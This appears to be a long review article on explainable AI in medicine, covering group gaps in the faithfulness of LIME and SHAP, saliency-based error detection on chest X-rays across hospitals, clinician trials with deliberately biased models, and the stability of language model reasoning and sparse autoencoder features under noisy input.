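Hospitals will have to face this bias for some time. The US Food and Drug Administration has drafted recommendations that manufacturers test oximeters across the range of skin pigmentation, using an objective measurement of skin tone. MedTech Dive reports that the draft recommends at least 150 participants, with at least a quarter in each of three skin-tone groups, whereas the 2013 guidance recommended at least 10. The draft was not final as of October 2026, and *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) lists it among the agency's second-tier priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

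### Explanations that are less faithful for some groups

Even with accurate measurements, an explanation method can describe a model better for some people than for others. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, tested this on data about income, bar exam results, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. For each dataset, they trained a logistic regression and a neural network as black boxes, then applied LIME, SHAP and two methods that imitate the whole black box with a simpler model. They measured faithfulness by how often the explanation's simple model predicted the same outcome as the black box. The table shows how many percentage points LIME's agreement for the worst-served group fell below its overall agreement.

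| Data | Groups compared | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Sex | 0.8 | 6.9 |
| Bar exam | Race | 2.0 | 21.4 |
| Intensive care | Sex | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Reoffending | Race | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The gaps in faithfulness between groups were large only for the neural networks on two of the four datasets. LIME fits a linear model, so it can approximate a logistic regression more closely than a neural network. On the income data, faithfulness differed by 20.6 points between the sexes, but the sex with the less faithful explanations was only 6.9 points below the overall figure. That sex must have made up about two-thirds of the people, so the majority had the worse explanations. Balagopalan and colleagues confirm that the group with the least faithful explanations is not always the minority.

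They also tried to close the gaps. Retraining LIME's simple models with extra weight on the cases they had got wrong reduced the gaps for neural networks on every dataset except the one on reoffending. For the simple decision trees that imitated the whole black box, balancing the groups in the training data made little difference overall, and in one case the gap grew. On the intensive care data, using only ten features that contained almost no information about a patient's sex reduced the differences in agreement to at most 0.6 points.

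SHAP had no gap when it used all the features, because its contributions always add up to the prediction. This guarantee is weak. In the oximeter table, the contributions add up exactly for both patients, and they would still add up if the hospital deleted skin tone and the model got the darker-skinned patient wrong. An explanation that matches the model's prediction may therefore not match the patient's true blood oxygen. Balagopalan and colleagues did not add measurement errors to their data, so any gaps caused by biased devices would be in addition to the ones they found.

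### When an explanation can expose bias

Explanations are most likely to expose bias when it comes from a distinct, recognisable feature of the input. Haufe and colleagues, although critical of current methods, cite a study by Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues in which explanations helped to reveal that a network relied on a watermark in its images. This was possible because the network used the watermark, a heatmap could highlight it in its own part of the picture, and people knew that it had no bearing on what the picture showed. The word "portable" on an X-ray meets the same conditions.

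When an explanation highlights a scanner's mark on a picture, the developer still has to find out why the network uses it. If staff use a portable scanner mainly for the sickest patients, its mark predicts disease, and a network that relies on the mark will fail at a hospital that uses the scanner for everyone. But if staff use the scanner equally for sick and healthy patients and it makes pictures too bright, the network may use the mark only to correct for brightness, and removing the mark would make the predictions worse. Wilming and colleagues note that explanation methods do not distinguish these cases. The developer can distinguish them by comparing how common the disease is among patients with and without the mark. Pasting the mark onto other pictures then shows how strongly it affects the predictions.

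An explanation can attribute a prediction only to the features the model received. If skin tone is not among them, it gets no attribution, and the effect of the oximeter's error is included in the attribution for oxygen. Comparing groups is of limited help because a difference can have more than one cause. If low oxygen contributes less to the risk scores of darker-skinned patients on average, their oximeters may read too high, or they may actually have more oxygen in their blood.

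Arterial blood samples can settle the question because they measure true oxygen saturation. A hospital can compare how much the oxygen reading contributes to the scores of darker-skinned and lighter-skinned patients with the same true saturation. The blood samples reveal the bias, and the explanation shows how much of it reaches each patient's score.

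## Do explanations help people or software catch wrong predictions?

Hospitals cannot take a reference measurement for every prediction, so developers offer explanations as an easier safeguard. If the heatmap shown beside a diagnosis highlights the patient's shoulder instead of the lungs, a doctor or a program should be able to tell that something has gone wrong. This safeguard matters most when a model moves to a new hospital, because different scanners and patients change which mistakes it makes.

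### An automatic check at three sites

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested whether a program could use heatmaps to catch errors. They trained a convolutional network (DenseNet-121) and a transformer (ViT-B/16) on chest X-rays from the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They then tested them on 21,834 other X-rays from the NIH, 720 from Stanford Hospital and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi. For each X-ray, each network predicted whether up to 12 findings, such as an enlarged heart or a collapsed lung, were present, for a total of 303,768 predictions per network.

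Between 47% and 66% of the findings the networks flagged were false alarms, depending on the site and the network. The networks also missed many findings, partly because the researchers had tuned the cut-off for flagging on NIH patients. At Stanford, the convolutional network still ranked patients fairly well by their risk of edema (fluid in the lungs), but it flagged only 0.8% of the cases, compared with 42.4% at the NIH.

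The researchers summarized each heatmap in one number, its anatomical enrichment:

enrichment = share of the attribution inside the chest / share of the picture that the chest covers

Enrichment is the chest's share of the attribution divided by its share of the picture. A heatmap spread evenly over the picture has an enrichment of 1. If the chest covers 60% of the picture and contains 90% of the attribution, the enrichment is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. The division adjusts for differences in how hospitals frame the chest.

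The failure-detection score measures how well any such number detects errors. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct flag has a higher number than a randomly chosen wrong flag, counting ties as half. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

Chapagai and colleagues compared enrichment with the network's confidence, which they measured mainly by the margin, the distance between its output and the cut-off. They built two detectors. The first used the margin and how well the network's predictions for an X-ray and its mirror image agreed, and the second also used enrichment. They fitted both detectors on half of the NIH test patients and tested them on the other half and at the other two sites.

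| Site | Network | Score of enrichment alone | Change from adding enrichment to confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | Convolutional | 0.484 | +0.002 |
| NIH | Transformer | 0.524 | 0.000 |
| Stanford | Convolutional | 0.487 | −0.009 |
| Stanford | Transformer | 0.536 | +0.005 |
| Hanoi | Convolutional | 0.618 | −0.023 |
| Hanoi | Transformer | 0.522 | +0.002 |

The margin alone scored a modest 0.607 to 0.685, but enrichment scored close to chance except for the convolutional network in Hanoi. The 95% confidence intervals rule out a gain of more than 0.011 from adding enrichment to the margin, for either network at any site. The same limit holds for findings that the networks did not flag.

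A likely reason is that false alarms also come from the chest. If a harmless shadow looks like a tumour to the network, the heatmap will highlight the shadow, and the shadow is in the lung. For the convolutional network, the median enrichment was between 1.55 and 1.67 for correct and wrong flags alike. The heatmaps did depend on what the networks had learned, since they passed the weight-randomization test. But in this network, the Grad-CAM heatmap contains the same evidence as the prediction. Before Grad-CAM sets the negative cells to zero,

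sum of all cells = number of cells × (class score − constant)

The heatmap shows how much each part of the picture contributed to the score, but not whether those parts are good evidence for it.

Enrichment is also a crude measure, because a heatmap over the healthy lung scores as high as one over the diseased lung. Chapagai and colleagues acknowledge that another summary, such as the disagreement between explanation methods, might work better. The heatmaps were not very precise. On 520 findings at Stanford, the brightest point fell inside the radiologists' outline 57.5% of the time for the convolutional network and 38.1% for the transformer. Other radiologists, asked to mark the most representative point, placed it inside the outline 88.8% of the time.

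### Why the detector got worse in Hanoi

Among NIH flags with similar confidence, those with more concentrated heatmaps were slightly more often wrong, so the detector for the convolutional network learned a negative weight for enrichment (−0.071 per standard deviation). In Hanoi, flags with concentrated heatmaps were more often right, so this weight shifted the detector's estimates in the wrong direction.

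Suppose the network flags two patients in Hanoi with equal confidence, but one heatmap's enrichment is one standard deviation above average and the other's is one standard deviation below. The NIH detector gives the flag with lower enrichment about 15% better odds of being correct. Refitting the detector on Hanoi data changed the weight on enrichment to +0.348, which gives the flag with higher enrichment about twice the odds of the other. A radiologist who used the NIH detector to decide which flag to check first would probably check them in the wrong order.

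Even the refitted detector was not clearly better than confidence alone. Enrichment raised its score by 0.009, with a 95% interval from −0.008 to 0.024. Keeping the more confident half of the convolutional network's flags in Hanoi would have reduced false alarms from 56.6% to 42.1%. Keeping the half with the highest enrichment would have reduced them only to 50.3%, and at the NIH it would have increased them from 63.6% to 64.8%.

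The reversal is smaller than it sounds, because the link at the NIH was so weak. The interval for enrichment alone there, 0.468 to 0.502, includes 0.5, the score expected from chance. But the score also changed between the hospitals with methods other than Grad-CAM. On smaller samples, it rose from 0.496 to 0.600 with LIME and from 0.454 to 0.556 with SHAP.

Much of the change probably came from the mix of findings. Suppose heatmaps for enlarged hearts are always concentrated on the chest, heatmaps for thickening of the lung's lining are always diffuse, and a network flags each finding 100 times at two hospitals:

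| Finding | Heatmap | Correct flags, hospital A | Correct flags, hospital B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | Concentrated | 30 | 70 |
| Thickened lining | Diffuse | 50 | 30 |

A concentrated heatmap suggests that a flag is wrong at hospital A and correct at hospital B, but within any one finding it doesn't help identify which flags are correct. The real data fit this pattern. When Chapagai and colleagues analysed each finding separately, the convolutional network's median score for enrichment was 0.51 at the NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi.

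Differences in the data may have contributed too. A program had extracted the NIH labels from radiology reports, so some apparent false alarms were probably real findings that the labels missed. In Hanoi, five radiologists agreed on each label. All the Hanoi X-rays were also taken from back to front, while nearly two in five at the NIH were taken from front to back. The study shows that a rule about heatmaps can fail at a new hospital, but it cannot separate the effects of the scanner, the patients and the labels. Explanations also varied in reliability between hospitals for software that rates surgeons' skill from videos. *A multi-institutional study using artificial intelligence to provide reliable and fair feedback* reports that the software's explanations were less reliable for one group of surgeons at one hospital, equally reliable for both groups at another, and less reliable for the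 opposite group at a third.

Enrichment was more informative about missed findings. When the convolutional network missed a disease, its heatmap for that disease tended to be more concentrated on the chest than when the disease was absent. This suggests near misses, where the evidence was strong but just below the cut-off, and the margin already captures most of that information. Refitting the detector at each new site raised the score for missed findings by 0.024 to 0.052 in three of the four combinations of network and new site. But refitting requires expert-labelled cases, and Chapagai and colleagues think a hospital would do better to use those cases to adjust the cut-offs.

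### Heatmaps and hidden shortcuts

Developers also use heatmaps before deployment, to check whether a network relies on a shortcut such as a hospital's tag in the corner of the X-ray. But in the 2022 comparison by Saporta and colleagues, seven heatmap methods located signs of disease less accurately than human experts did. Chapagai and colleagues also cite Arun and colleagues (2021), among others, as showing that several methods fail tests of localization, robustness and repeatability. If a heatmap is imprecise or hard to reproduce, a bright spot in the wrong place may be an error in the heatmap method rather than a sign that the network looked there.

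Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2021), in *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, examined whether networks with better-placed heatmaps also work better on new data. They deliberately built shortcuts into the training data. In one task, 90% of the healthy patients came from one hospital and 90% of those with an enlarged heart came from another, and the test data reversed this relationship. In a second task, most of the pneumonia X-rays were taken from one direction in the training data and from the opposite direction in the test data.

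The researchers then tried several ways to make a network ignore everything outside the region that matters for the diagnosis. ActDiff penalizes the network if its internal activity changes when the pixels outside that region are scrambled. GradMask penalizes large gradients outside the region. In the table, accuracy is the probability that the network ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one. Overlap measures how closely the brightest part of the Integrated Gradients heatmap matches the region, where 1 is a perfect match.

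| Task | Training | Accuracy | Heatmap overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| Enlarged heart | ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Pneumonia | Ordinary | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Pneumonia | ActDiff | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Pneumonia | GradMask | 0.49 | 0.08 |

For enlarged hearts, ActDiff greatly improved the heatmaps, but accuracy stayed far below the 0.93 that an ordinary network reached when the training data contained no shortcut. A developer who looked only at the heatmaps might have thought the problem was solved. For pneumonia, ActDiff made the network much more accurate, although its heatmaps overlapped even less with the disease. GradMask produced the best heatmaps for pneumonia, but its predictions were no better than guessing.

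A shortcut can be in the same part of an image as the disease. If one hospital's X-rays are brighter, the lungs are brighter too, and a network can rely on the brightness while its heatmap highlights the right organ. Better heatmaps and better accuracy did occur together in artificial images where the shortcut was a small box in a corner. Viviano and colleagues caution that they used small samples and unusually large shifts, so the relationship between heatmap quality and accuracy might be stronger in other settings.

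Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether people can find a shortcut they do not already suspect. They trained networks on images in which a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background always accompanied one class. To check whether a network relied on the shortcut, they added it to images the network had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as defective if this changed the prediction to the shortcut's class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it did so less than 10% of the time.

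Four gradient-based methods usually highlighted the tag when the images contained one. On X-rays of children's hands, their heatmaps had a similarity of 0.65 to 0.81 to a heatmap that marked only the tag. But the methods often highlighted the tag for normal networks too, with similarities of 0.46 to 0.61, so a developer could easily reject a good network. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background. Heatmaps also can't highlight the tag if the developer inspects only images without it.

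In a blinded experiment, the researchers asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, how likely they would be to recommend a network that recognized dog breeds. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The median ratings for the defective network were:

| Explanation | Not told about possible shortcuts | Told about possible shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
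| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 |

Explanations made people more hesitant, but their ratings moved only to the middle of the scale. Only one group rejected the network. Its members knew what kind of shortcut to look for and used concept scores, which measure how much a preselected concept, such as "striped pattern", affects the predictions. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that explanations can confirm a suspicion about a visible shortcut but are a poor way to discover one.

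### Clinicians who saw a biased model

A doctor might notice errors that an automatic detector misses, because the doctor has information the detector lacks, such as the patient's history and laboratory results. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in a randomized study of 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states (*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, 2023). Participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. For each patient, they judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease each were to be a cause.

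Each participant first judged two cases without AI. They then saw six cases with predictions, three from a standard model and three from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or older. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see a heatmap with each prediction and 231 to see only the prediction. Malcom and Smith report in the University of Michigan's account of the study, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, that the biased model's heatmaps highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

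Without AI, participants were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how the predictions changed this figure, in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The heatmaps recovered 2.3 of the points lost to the biased model, but the interval for this difference runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the study is compatible with no benefit or a benefit of several points. The heatmaps were still far from sufficient, since clinicians who saw them did worse than without AI, by 4.9 points even at the favourable end of the interval for that comparison.

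The test was easier than real practice in one way, because the researchers chose biases that the heatmaps could show. A heatmap over an X-ray would not reveal, for example, that an oximeter reads too high. But the test was harder in other ways. Participants saw only three cases from the biased model, so they had little chance to notice a pattern. They also judged written cases and could not examine the patient or order another test.

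Later research has found similar results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Of the 33 that measured trust directly, 24 found that explanations increased it. Only six directly tested whether explanations make clinicians less likely to accept wrong predictions uncritically. Two found that they did, two found the opposite, one had mixed results and one found no effect. In one of the two studies that found a harmful effect, clinicians accepted 86% of the predictions, even though the researchers had deliberately included misclassified cases.

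The review also includes studies in which AI advice helped but explanations added little. Thirty-five neurosurgeons diagnosed brain scans with 82.5% accuracy on their own, 87.7% with AI predictions and 88.5% when they also saw SmoothGrad maps. The last increase was not statistically significant. When 45 emergency physicians used a model with Grad-CAM heatmaps during real shifts, they did not change their diagnoses. However, about two-thirds of the 51 studies had at most 10 clinicians, and Ud Din and colleagues rated about 60% as having a high risk of bias.

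Some kinds of explanation may be worse than others. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026), physicians saw one correct and one incorrect AI diagnosis with each kind of explanation. About half trusted the incorrect ones, and heatmaps led to the most wrong answers. The best combination was a box around the suspicious area and a written report, but 32% of the physicians' diagnoses with it were still wrong and another 20% were partly wrong.

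### Studies that found a benefit

Other studies found that explanations improve decisions. In an experiment by Julian Senoner and colleagues, cited in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, radiologists identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately with heatmaps than with AI predictions alone. The article argues that explanations can help people tell correct outputs from incorrect ones even if they do not reliably expose shortcuts. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, describes a study that varied whether the advice was right and found that clinicians with explanations were better overall at accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* (Genc, Ahsen and Zhang, 2025) reports an online experiment in which 4,302 people without medical training classified radiology reports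 as normal or abnormal, and explanations improved their performance.

But an increase in overall accuracy does not show that people catch more errors. If p is the share of AI predictions that are correct, then

clinician's accuracy = p × (accuracy when the AI is right) + (1 − p) × (accuracy when the AI is wrong)

An explanation that only makes advice more persuasive makes people more accurate when the AI is right and less accurate when it is wrong. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites work by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations written by a language model made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained many errors.

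Suppose explanations raise a doctor's accuracy from 85% to 95% when the AI is right and lower it from 60% to 40% when the AI is wrong. Their effect then depends on how good the AI is:

| Doctor's overall accuracy | AI right 90% of the time | AI right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 82.5% | 72.5% |
| With explanations | 89.5% | 67.5% |

Explanations would produce a 7-point benefit in a trial at the hospital that trained the model, but a 5-point loss after a move to a site where the model was much less accurate. They help only as long as the model is right more than two-thirds of the time.

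*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent benefit, from a randomized experiment in which 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and scans. One group worked without AI. The others received advice from GPT-4, an older language model, in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI (95% interval 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the plain diagnosis (0.3 to 14.2).

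Spitzer and colleagues attribute the gain from step-by-step reasoning to radiologists checking the reasoning and correcting the model's errors, but the results on wrong advice give this explanation little support. When GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed the diagnosis 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with the plain format. GPT-4 was also right in 16 of the 20 cases with step-by-step reasoning and 15 with the plain format, so part of the gain may have come from better advice. Step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect in an analysis limited to cases where all the formats were equally right or equally wrong, although Spitzer and colleagues note that this analysis leaves out cases where AI support made a larger difference.

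The format affected how often radiologists accepted errors. When shown the list of five diagnoses, they followed a wrong top suggestion 63% to 80% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the list looks complete and discourages doctors from thinking of other possibilities.

Some studies that report benefits cannot show whether explanations help people catch errors. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only correct advice. In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, 20 physicians predicted whether treatment would control a patient's lung cancer. Their accuracy rose from 57% to 65% after they saw a model's prediction and SHAP values together, but the improvement may have come from the prediction alone. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* tested the effects of predictions and explanations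 separately as clinicians estimated the age of a pregnancy. The predictions reduced clinicians' errors, but adding explanations did not significantly change how much clinicians relied on the model.

### Better explanations or trained readers

Defenders of explanations can reply that these results come from people who had barely learned to use the particular tools tested. The vignette study's lead author, Sarah Jabbour, says that clinicians need to understand what an explanation means and that developers still have much to do to make this possible. Clinicians who see a heatmap highlighting bone in an 80-year-old's X-ray must infer that the model is using age to predict pneumonia. A written statement that it is doing so might be easier to challenge.

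There is some evidence that better-designed explanations help. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes a study by Prinster and colleagues in which radiologists were more accurate with explanations of the individual image than with explanations based on typical examples. It also reports that people often accept wrong suggestions unless the interface makes them stop and review the advice. Similarly, in the two studies in the review by Ud Din and colleagues where explanations improved safety, one made the AI's advice harder to accept without thinking, and the other presented contrasting explanations. However, in another study from that review, more elaborate explanations made 28 clinicians less accurate when assessing breast cancer cases.

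Medical experience helps people catch wrong predictions, but not reliably. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammogram suggestions that were presented as coming from an AI. The experiment did not test explanations. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. Training in how a specific model fails might help more than general experience. But in the dog-breed experiment, people who had been told about possible shortcuts rejected the defective network only when they also had the right explanation tool, so training and explanation design would have to be tested together.

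A suitable trial would randomly assign clinicians to see the prediction alone, with the model's confidence, or with the improved explanation. It would train half of each group. The confidence group is essential because confidence was the most reliable warning in the X-ray study. The cases should come from a hospital that did not supply the training data and should include the model's real mistakes there, in realistic proportions.

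The trial should also include misleading explanations as a control. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* did this in 10 cases by shuffling the features and their contributions without telling the clinicians. If clinicians do equally well with shuffled explanations, they are not benefiting from the content.

*Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's initial decision, the AI's result and the final decision. Researchers can then count how often the AI turns a wrong decision into a right one and how often it turns a right one into a wrong one. The main result should be the accuracy of the final decisions when the AI is wrong, reported next to their accuracy when it is right, so that readers don't mistake a more persuasive explanation for a more informative one.

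Such a trial would have to be large. Jabbour and colleagues' estimate of 2.3 points had a margin of error of about 5 points. Reducing that margin to 2.3 points would take about 2,100 clinicians, with the same design and three biased cases per person. The trial would need fewer clinicians if each saw more wrong predictions, but too many would make the AI look unreliable and make all the clinicians wary.

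To cover measurement errors, the trial would also need faulty inputs, which can matter a great deal. The thyroid review describes an experiment in which 20 people scanned the same five patients with ultrasound, and the AI's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on who held the probe. For the hospital risk score, researchers could show some clinicians the patient's true saturation of 90 and others the faulty reading of 93. Within each group, some would see the score with its explanation and others only the score. Researchers would then count how many clinicians order an arterial blood test. If the explanation helps to catch the error, it should increase orders among clinicians with the faulty reading, without a similar increase among those with the accurate reading.

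## Do explanations of language models withstand noisy input?

Most of the experiments so far used images or tables, but hospitals also use language models, for instance to help answer patients' messages. Noise in text includes patients' misspellings, stray spaces inserted by software, and different wordings for the same symptom. Language models process text as tokens, which are whole words or common fragments of words, so even one wrong letter can greatly change the input. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that a typo can split a familiar word into rare fragments.

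People explain a language model's answer with the reasons the model writes out or with features researchers extract from its internal activity. Harmless noise can change the answer, or change only the reasons. Even if neither changes, the reasons may have had no influence on the answer, in which case the explanation is stable but not faithful.

### Answers that depend on the wording

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) edited 61 cancer cases and 147 health questions from the online forum Reddit in nine ways that should not affect medical advice. They used simple rules to add typos, extra spaces or exclamation marks and to change the capitalization. They used a language model to swap or remove the patient's gender or to make the tone uncertain or colourful. Four language models, all from 2024 or earlier, then advised the patients.

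Language models choose their words partly at random, so the advice can change even when the question does not. Gourabathina and colleagues therefore asked the original questions again and subtracted the resulting changes in advice. The table shows the additional changes caused by three of the edits, in percentage points.

| Edit | Managing the problem at home | Visiting a clinician | Using a clinical resource |
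|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 7.0 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Colourful tone | 12.9 | 5.4 | 6.9 |

Some changes were dangerous. Extra spaces made the models wrongly switch to recommending care at home about 3 points more often. When the models diagnosed patients from written case descriptions, typos lowered their accuracy by 7.0 points and extra spaces lowered it by 8.7. The study measured only the models' answers, not the reasons they gave for them.

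A dramatic tone could tell a doctor something about the patient, so *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) counts only cases in which most physicians gave the same recommendation before and after the edit. On the original messages, GPT-4o agreed with the reference answers 91.7% of the time, slightly more than individual clinicians did (90.5%). A colourful tone lowered its agreement by 10.1 points and that of another model, Qwen2.5-32B, by 15.9 points. These figures also measure the models' recommendations rather than the reasons for them.

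A test needs a check like this because software can easily miss a change in meaning. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026) warns that "patient denies chest pain" may get a high similarity score with a sentence that means the opposite.

Overall accuracy can also hide how often rewording the input changes a model's answers. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tested four systems that answer questions about tissue slides. Paraphrasing the questions had no detectable effect on accuracy, yet it changed 8% to 23% of the answers. *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (2026) likewise found that instructions with similar accuracy can differ greatly in how often rephrasing them changes the answer.

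Current models are much better but still not fully consistent. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The questions form 136 families of four close variants, which differ in details such as names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture. Each model answered every question six times.

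The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. On average, they would answer all four variants correctly four times each an estimated 85.8% of the time. If every answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, 16 correct answers in a row would occur only 61% of the time. The estimate is higher because failures cluster on particular questions. Among the 12 best models, when a family of variants had any failures, they were all on a single variant in 61% to 85% of cases.

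Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model never got right and half from answers that varied between tries. Repeating a question can therefore expose only some of the errors. Questions with images were harder. By the strict standard, the nine best models passed 83% to 97% of the text-only families but 64% to 89% of the families with images.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had failed, so the failure rates are not typical of everyday use. Close variants of a question can have different correct answers, so they are a harder test than paraphrases. The questions were not clinical, and the researchers graded only the answers.

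### Reasons that change while the answer stays the same

Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, examined the reasons as well. They gave six models 150 multiple-choice questions from a medical exam dataset and asked for an answer, step-by-step reasoning and a list of three to five key clinical concepts. They asked each question ten times without changing a word, then asked three paraphrases of it. To compare two lists of concepts, they used

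overlap = number of concepts in both lists / number of concepts in either list

Two lists of five that share one concept have an overlap of 1/9, or 0.11. The last column of the table comes from a separate test in which the researchers removed each cited concept from the question.

| Model | Same answer when repeated | Overlap of concepts when repeated | Same answer when paraphrased | Cited concepts whose removal changed the answer |
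|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 92% | 0.13 | 84% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 | 83% | 0.03 | 70% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92% | 0.11 | 86% | 33% |
| MiniMax | 91% | 0.06 | 86% | 13% |
| MedGemma | 96% | 0.07 | 90% | 23% |
| OpenBioLLM | 73% | 0.03 | 49% | 28% |

MedGemma nearly always gave the same answer but rarely cited the same concepts. Some of the concepts may have differed only in name, since "cardiac anomalies" and "overriding great vessel" could refer to the same finding. The full reasoning texts were much more alike, with average similarity scores of 0.66 to 0.89 on a scale where 1 means identical.

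A low overlap after a paraphrase is weak evidence that the paraphrase changed the reasons, because they vary so much even without noise. Bolla and colleagues report this overlap for only one case, a newborn with a cleft palate and a heart defect, where it was 0.04. That is below GPT-4o-mini's average of 0.13 for repeated questions, but one of the three paraphrases also changed the diagnosis. None of these clinical studies shows how often a harmless edit changes the reasons while the answer stays the same.

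Randomness also explains much of the change in answers after paraphrasing. If GPT-4o-mini gives its usual answer 92% of the time, two runs of an unchanged question should agree 85% (0.92²) to 92% of the time. After paraphrasing, 84% of its answers stayed the same. If both tests used the same random sampling, the new wording itself changed about 1% to 8% of the answers.

### Reasons that did not determine the answer

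The removal test measures faithfulness. In the newborn's case, GPT-4o-mini predicted low parathyroid hormone and cited five concepts. Removing the heart defect from the question changed the answer, but removing the facial features and cleft palate did not. Across all models and questions, removing a cited concept changed the answer only 23.3% of the time.

The other 77% of cited concepts may still have played a part. Suppose a patient has three findings and any two are enough for the diagnosis. Removing one finding never changes the answer, so the explanation scores 0 even if the model used all three. Such overlap could also explain why removal mattered less for correct answers (21%) than for incorrect ones (40%), since easy cases often contain several signs of the same disease. Bolla and colleagues instead suspect that models reach many correct answers through shortcuts and then add plausible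 reasons.

The test can also make reasons look more important than they are. OpenBioLLM gave its usual answer 73% of the time, so two runs of the same question would differ at least 27% of the time. Removing a concept changed its answer 28% of the time, hardly more than would be expected by chance if the answers were sampled the same way.

Testing only the concepts that an explanation cites cannot reveal a reason that it omits. To find such omissions, *Walk the Talk?* (2025) estimates how much each concept affects the answer and compares that with how often the explanations mention it. It uses 50 responses per question to reduce the influence of chance. In one medical question, the patient's mental status had the largest effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, but the model's explanations never mentioned it. Across all the medical questions, GPT-3.5 had a moderate faithfulness score of 0.50,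 with a wide 90% interval from 0.18 to 0.77. Both models are now old, so these results are weak evidence about current ones.

Researchers have therefore measured changed answers and unfaithful reasons on medical questions, but these experiments did not cover loan applications or court files.

### Features that disappear when the wording changes

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that represents a language model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a dictionary of thousands. Researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it, so a list of the active features can serve as an explanation. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on the same internal activity to detect one property, such as whether a message is malicious.

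In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) showed that a deliberately chosen change to a single token can greatly alter which features are active. In a milder test, a language model produced 50 versions of each text, each with one word replaced by a synonym. On average, 66% to 73% of the most active features stayed the same, depending on the model and the autoencoder. The texts were mostly 5 to 30 tokens long, so one word was a noticeable part of each.

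Yet none of the individual features that Li and colleagues tracked, those with the highest and lowest activity for each text, switched on or off. The strongest features therefore seem to stay active when a synonym replaces a word, and most of the changes probably occur among weaker ones.

*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains why weaker features disappear in autoencoders that score every feature and keep only the k highest. Suppose k is 3 and the four highest scores are 5, 4, 2.01 and 2.00. If a paraphrase raises the fourth score to 2.02, the fourth feature replaces the third, although the model's internal activity has barely changed. A gradient jumps in a similar way when a unit switches on or off.

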